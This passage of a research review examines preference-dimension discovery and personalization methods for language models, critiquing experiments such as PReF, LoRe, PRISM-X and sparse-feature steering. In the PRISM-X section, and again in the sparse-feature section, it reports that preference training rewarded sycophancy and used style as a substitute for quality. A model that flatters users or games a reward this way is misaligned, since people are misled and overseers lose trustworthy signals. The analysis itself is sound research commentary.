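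A name based on routing describes when an expert applies, not what it rewards, because the router reads only the prompt. An expert for personal advice would get the same name whether it rewarded warmth or bluntness. Three of the 20 experts have nearly identical routing patterns, and all three received names related to advice or suggestions. To learn what each one rewards, a researcher would still have to compare the responses it scores highly with those it scores poorly.

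Wang and colleagues report a mean description fidelity of 0.38 for their sparse mixture, against 0.21 for Movva and colleagues' method and 0.09 for SARM. Recognizing a maths prompt is easier than judging which of two responses is more opinionated, so the gap doesn't show that the mixture's experts capture preferences better. The sparse mixture predicted 84% of the choices and Movva and colleagues' method 60%, but that test includes mathematics and code, which Movva and colleagues exclude because text embeddings are unlikely to reveal whether an answer is correct.

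In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether the associations between experts and attributes affect the model's behaviour. They trained a mixture of ten experts on RPR with the criterion written in the prompt, and for each attribute picked the expert that handled the most examples of it. At test time they removed the criterion and increased that expert's weight. With full weight, the chosen expert corrected more than 60% of the predictions that the other experts had got wrong. However, randomly chosen experts also changed many predictions, and the average margin over the strongest baseline was 4.2 points. Much of the effect seems to come from differences between the experts, and a smaller part from choosing the right one.

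### Writing the names first

*From Weights to Words* reverses the usual order by naming the dimensions before finding their directions in the embedding space. A language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, each with a low and a high end, and then judges many pairs on every dimension. A Bradley–Terry fit turns these judgements into scores, and a regression finds the embedding direction that best predicts each dimension's scores. For chatbot responses, the 15 names include conciseness, structure, emotional resonance and formality.

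The names are easy to understand, but the 15 dimensions together capture only 6% of the variance among chatbot responses, which is 14% of what 15 principal components would capture. The dimensions also overlap. On average, the other 14 predict 46% of the variance in each one, compared with 10–17% for the dimensions found for wines, films and moral dilemmas. Some overlap is expected because the list includes both "conciseness" and "efficiency".

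Low coverage need not matter if the dimensions are the ones people care about. In one experiment 450 people judged moral dilemmas, and in another 449 people chose films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers fitted personal weights on ten named dimensions. Predictions were more accurate than with ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Ten principal components did about as well as the named dimensions on films and somewhat worse on dilemmas, so naming the dimensions did not reduce accuracy. The experiments did not include chatbot responses, where the named dimensions cover much less.

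Participants in some groups could also correct what the model had inferred from each choice. For films, letting people confirm or remove inferences such as "you like action intensity" did not improve predictions (a change of −0.7 points, within noise), but they clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to the one made without their corrections. People's approval of a description is therefore poor evidence that it predicts their choices, which also limits what ratings of interpretability can establish.

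This method avoids attribute labels only in the sense that people don't have to annotate responses or supply a list of qualities. The reasons come from the options themselves, so the dimensions can reflect a particular domain. But the language model still labels attributes when it judges pairs on conciseness or formality, and those labels are subject to any biases it has. The method doesn't use human choices to find the dimensions, so it would find the same ones if every participant had chosen at random.

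| Method | How the dimensions arise | What a name describes | Where human choices enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | Sparse features of response pairs, named afterwards | A difference between responses | Weights on the features |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward heads and a router trained together, named afterwards | A type of prompt | Throughout |
| *From Weights to Words* | A language model's reasons, turned into directions afterwards | A quality of an option | Each person's weights |

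Movva and colleagues also rely on a language model and find their features without using choices, but their features exist before anyone describes them. A description can therefore be wrong, as it was for about 12 of every 32 features. It can also be surprising. The strongest preference on LMArena was against answers that refused harmful requests, which a model might never suggest if asked for good reasons to prefer one answer.

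## Using recovered dimensions to change what models write

A dimension can have an accurate name and predict choices well but still be a poor guide for changing what a model writes. Predicting choices only requires ranking existing responses, whereas a system that generates text to maximize a reward will favour unusually high-scoring responses, which may score highly for the wrong reason. Suppose long answers in a dataset are usually warm too, and a method gives Chloe a weight of 1 on both length and warmth, although she cares only about warmth. These weights will still predict most of her choices. But they will score a very long, neutral response (length 4, warmth 0) above a warm one (length 1, warmth 2), by 4 points to 3.

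Several experiments have used recovered dimensions to change responses or training data. The changes are often large, but there is little evidence that they suit particular people. In the largest trial with real users, weighting the dimensions for each person added little to the benefit of training on everyone's choices.

### Choosing questions for a new user

PReF needs a new user's weights w before it can personalize anything. To estimate them, it asks the user about the most uncertain pair, a rule derived from a worst-case calculation. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

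The answers so far are compatible with a range of weights around w, which form an ellipsoid C. If two responses differ by φ in the learned reward functions, the uncertainty about the pair is the largest error in the predicted gap w·φ that any of these weights would imply:

U(φ) = max over w′ in C of |w′·φ − w·φ| = ζ√(φᵀH⁻¹φ).

As before, H measures how much the earlier questions revealed about each direction, plus a constant β. The factor ζ is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect which question comes next. The ideal φ points in the direction that the earlier questions measured least. Shenfeld and colleagues propose generating two responses that differ in exactly that direction, so the system doesn't have to find a suitable pair.

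However, PReF's choice of question depends on the arbitrary scale of the reward functions. If β is 0.5 and the length and warmth functions have equal scales, PReF will follow a close comparison on length with a question about warmth. If the length function is ten times larger, PReF will ask about length twice before asking about warmth, even though the user's possible tastes are the same.

### From weights to text

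The simplest way to use the weights is to generate many candidate responses and pick the one with the highest personal reward. This works even with a model like GPT-4o, whose parameters outside researchers cannot change, but at least one of the candidates must suit the user.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, tested whether it usually does. They sampled candidates from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on nine datasets and measured how closely each candidate's wording matched what the user had actually written. The closest match's score kept rising as they sampled more candidates, but the score of the candidate chosen by general reward models levelled off almost immediately. A small network that read the generator's internal states, including its representation of the user's history, chose better candidates than all four reward models on every dataset.

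The gap between the best candidate and the reward models' pick overstates what a real selector could gain, because the best match in a larger pool will score higher even if the candidates differ only by chance in word choice. Matching a user's own writing is also a different goal from writing what the user would like to read.

Another approach adjusts the probability of each token as the model writes. For PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues used value-augmented sampling, which favours tokens expected to lead to a high final reward. Because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, a system with a shared basis can learn one estimate per reward function and combine them for any user. Ma and colleagues also adjusted tokens with their small network, but only where the generator was uncertain. This recovered part of the benefit of picking from a pool while writing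 only one response, though most of it still required a pool.

Bose and colleagues suggest a third approach for LoRe, which is to train one language model, or policy, for each basis function and combine the policies using the user's weights. They draw on earlier methods for balancing known objectives such as harmlessness and conciseness. Suppose policy πₖ maximizes the reward Rₖ, with a penalty of strength η for departing from the original model π₀. The ideal policy is proportional to π₀ exp(Rₖ/η). If the weights sum to one, then

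π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂ × … ∝ π₀ exp((w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …)/η),

which is exactly the ideal policy for the user's combined reward. For example, combining Ana's and Ben's policies with equal weights gives Chloe's, because their opposite tastes in length cancel and their shared taste for warmth remains. LoRe's constraint on the weights makes its columns harder to interpret, but it is useful here because it keeps the original model's influence at the right strength.

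The formula applies to whole responses from perfectly trained policies. Multiplying the policies' probabilities token by token only approximates it. Bose and colleagues' main experiments measure how well LoRe predicts choices, so they don't test whether the combined policies write better responses.

### PReF's trial with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues tested generated text on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. PReF had learned its basis of reward functions from the users GPT-4o simulated in Attributes, so the trial also tested whether that basis would transfer to humans.

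Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF selected the first 15 comparisons and used them to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's default answer and the other was a personalized revision. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the default answer in many styles, such as formal and enthusiastic, and picked the version with the highest reward for that volunteer. The volunteers did not know that the task had two phases.

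The personalized responses won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%). Because the interval excludes 50%, this is good evidence that these volunteers preferred the revised answers overall. It is weaker evidence that PReF had learned their individual tastes. For instance, if most of them liked answers more engaging than GPT-4o's default, revisions chosen with any volunteer's weights might have won.

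The natural control would use another volunteer's weights to pick from the same pool of revisions, but the appendix doesn't describe one. Shenfeld and colleagues say they revised the default answer to limit other differences between the two responses, but only the personalized response was revised. A randomly chosen revision would have shown how much of the preference came from rewriting alone.

Some volunteers preferred the personalized response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. If every volunteer had the same 67% chance of preferring it, 420 comparisons would give an interval of roughly 62% to 72%, about half as wide as the published one. This suggests that the volunteers differed, but they may have differed in how much they liked a change that wasn't tailored to any of them. The histogram of individual results covers 25 participants instead of 28, and the paper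 doesn't explain why.

*Less Is Personal* (2026), which tests written user profiles instead of reward weights, shows why the control matters. Replacing each user's profile with one from another user with similar content lowered an overall quality index only from 100.0 to 99.1. The same swap lowered a more specific measure, how much the profile raised the probability of the user's own text, by about 40%. The profiles therefore contained personal information, but the quality index hardly depended on it.

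### What model judges can show

Shenfeld and colleagues ran a larger comparison on PRISM, with a language model as the judge. PReF's responses beat unpersonalized ones 76.7% of the time after five answers from each user and 80.2% of the time after ten. Responses generated with the system prompts that PRISM's participants wrote for themselves won 61.9% of the time.

This comparison probably favours PReF. GPT-4o, playing the participants, gave the five or ten answers PReF learned from, and the judge was apparently a similar simulation. PReF could therefore learn the simulated user's tastes directly, including any that the real participant didn't share, whereas the participants wrote their system prompts to suit themselves.

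A model judge can show that a method moves text towards a consistent target, which helps check that the reward functions and decoding work together. It can't show that the target matches a person's preferences. Bose and colleagues add that judges trained on pooled preferences tend to favour dominant tastes and undervalue minority ones.

The *PRISM-X* trial by Kirk and colleagues indicates how large this problem is. GPT-4o read each participant's conversations with four models and ranked them on that person's behalf. It identified the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o also ranked the first conversation it read as the best more than twice as often as the last.

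### Trials with real users

The human study in *PRISM-X* is the best available test of personal weights in generated text. The 530 returning participants talked to four models without knowing which was which: an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM choices, a model fine-tuned with a personal component for each participant, and a model given a prompt describing the participant.

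The personal component resembles a shared reward basis in that each participant has their own weights on a shared set of vectors. The weighted sum of these vectors becomes ten artificial tokens placed before the prompt. The shared components are therefore inputs to the language model, whereas in PReF and LoRe they are reward functions.

| Model | Chosen for its first response | Rating compared with the unmodified model (0–100 scale) |
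|---|---|---|
| Personalized fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuning on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personalized prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from fine-tuning on pooled choices. Personalization added a statistically significant 1.5 points. Participants also ranked the personalized model first more often after a full conversation, but this difference was not statistically significant. These results are broadly consistent with the null result for user deviations on Community Alignment, where the benefit also came from the shared part of the reward.

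Even the 1.5 points may not all reflect personal taste, because the two fine-tuned models also had different training objectives. Kirk and colleagues could have tested this by giving some participants another person's tokens, or the generic tokens the model uses for strangers. But the test may also understate what personalization can do, because the weights came from choices made two years earlier, although 92% of participants agreed that their original descriptions of their preferences still applied. The poor result for prompting may not apply to stronger models, and much of prompting's disadvantage came from shorter responses.

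Fine-tuning also changed the responses in unrequested ways. Both fine-tuned models wrote longer answers, and an extra 100 characters in a first response was associated with 57% higher odds of being chosen. An AI grader rated both models as more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with these traits, even after adjusting for length. A reward learned from such ratings could make a model more flattering while appearing to improve it.

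Longer trials need a control without personalization too. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who asked language models for advice every day for five days. They compared models personalized using past conversations or an intake survey with a model that was not personalized. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use, so a study of only personalized models could have attributed those changes to personalization.

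### Reversing a harmful preference

Developers can also use a recovered dimension to correct training data for everyone. Movva and colleagues did this with the sparse feature for refusals, which LMArena voters strongly disliked. In pairs with high values of this feature, one response typically refused a toxic request correctly while the other often provided unsafe content, and voters usually chose the unsafe one.

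They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the edited data. On the safety portion of the benchmark RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 swaps. The paper's abstract reports this difference in percentage points as a "37%" safety gain. Chance is 25%, so the original data had trained the reward model to favour unsafe answers, and the corrected model still chose wrongly more than half the time. Accuracy on other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

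This is strong evidence that the feature identifies influential training pairs, since the two data releases contained about 240,000 votes before filtering. It doesn't show that the correction requires a sparse autoencoder. Once developers know about the problem, they could instead ask a language model to find refusals of harmful requests and swap those pairs. The autoencoder was mainly useful for revealing the problem without anyone having to suspect it first.

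Movva and colleagues also did not train an assistant with the reward model, so we don't know whether the assistant would write safer answers or simply refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Swapping labels deliberately overrides what voters chose, so the improvement reflects the researchers' judgement about safety rather than a better account of the voters' preferences.

The same correction also changes the models' rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models' ratings changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

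### Steering sparse features during training

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) came closer to controlling the text itself. They kept a Gemma 2 language model fixed and trained a small adapter to adjust sparse features of the model's internal state at one layer. For each token, the adapter can strengthen a feature, weaken it or leave it unchanged. Because the adapter can only act through these features, researchers can inspect which ones preference training relies on.

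The adapter was trained on UltraFeedback, with preferences scored by a reward model instead of people. It was trained to make preferred responses more probable per token than rejected ones by a set margin. It did so, but its answers were much worse. The table gives the preference loss (lower is better), the win rate of generated answers against a fixed reference model, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and accuracy on school mathematics problems.

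| Model | Features the adapter could change | Preference loss | Win rate | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 6.99 | 8.5% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 2B | All | 2.58 | 1.0% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | All except style | 3.90 | 2.9% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 6.09 | 34.7% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | All | 2.46 | 0.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | All except style | 2.62 | 5.6% | 19% |

These results are possible because the objective only compares the probabilities of existing responses and doesn't measure what the model writes on its own. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed some features to extreme values, since their objective had no explicit penalty for departing from the original model. A conventionally fine-tuned 9B model had a similar loss of 2.74 but kept its mathematical ability, so preference training doesn't always cause such a collapse.

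To find out which features mattered, Ferrao and colleagues used a language model to sort them by their descriptions into style, such as punctuation and lists, and alignment, such as honesty and safety. They then cancelled the adapter's changes to one group at a time. In the 2B model, cancelling the style changes raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while cancelling the alignment changes raised it only to 2.63. In the 9B model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the alignment changes. They conclude that the adapter uses style as a substitute for quality.

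The evidence for this is stronger in the smaller model. According to the reported figures, style features made up about 42% of the features active under the 9B adapter, and alignment features about 9%. Cancelling the style changes therefore removed nearly five times as much activity as cancelling the alignment changes, but raised the loss only 3.6 times as much. In the 2B model, it removed about 4 times as much activity and raised the loss about 50 times as much, so activity alone can't explain the difference in loss. Retraining without style features, as in the table, restored only a small part of the lost writing quality in either model, so most of the damage must have other causes.
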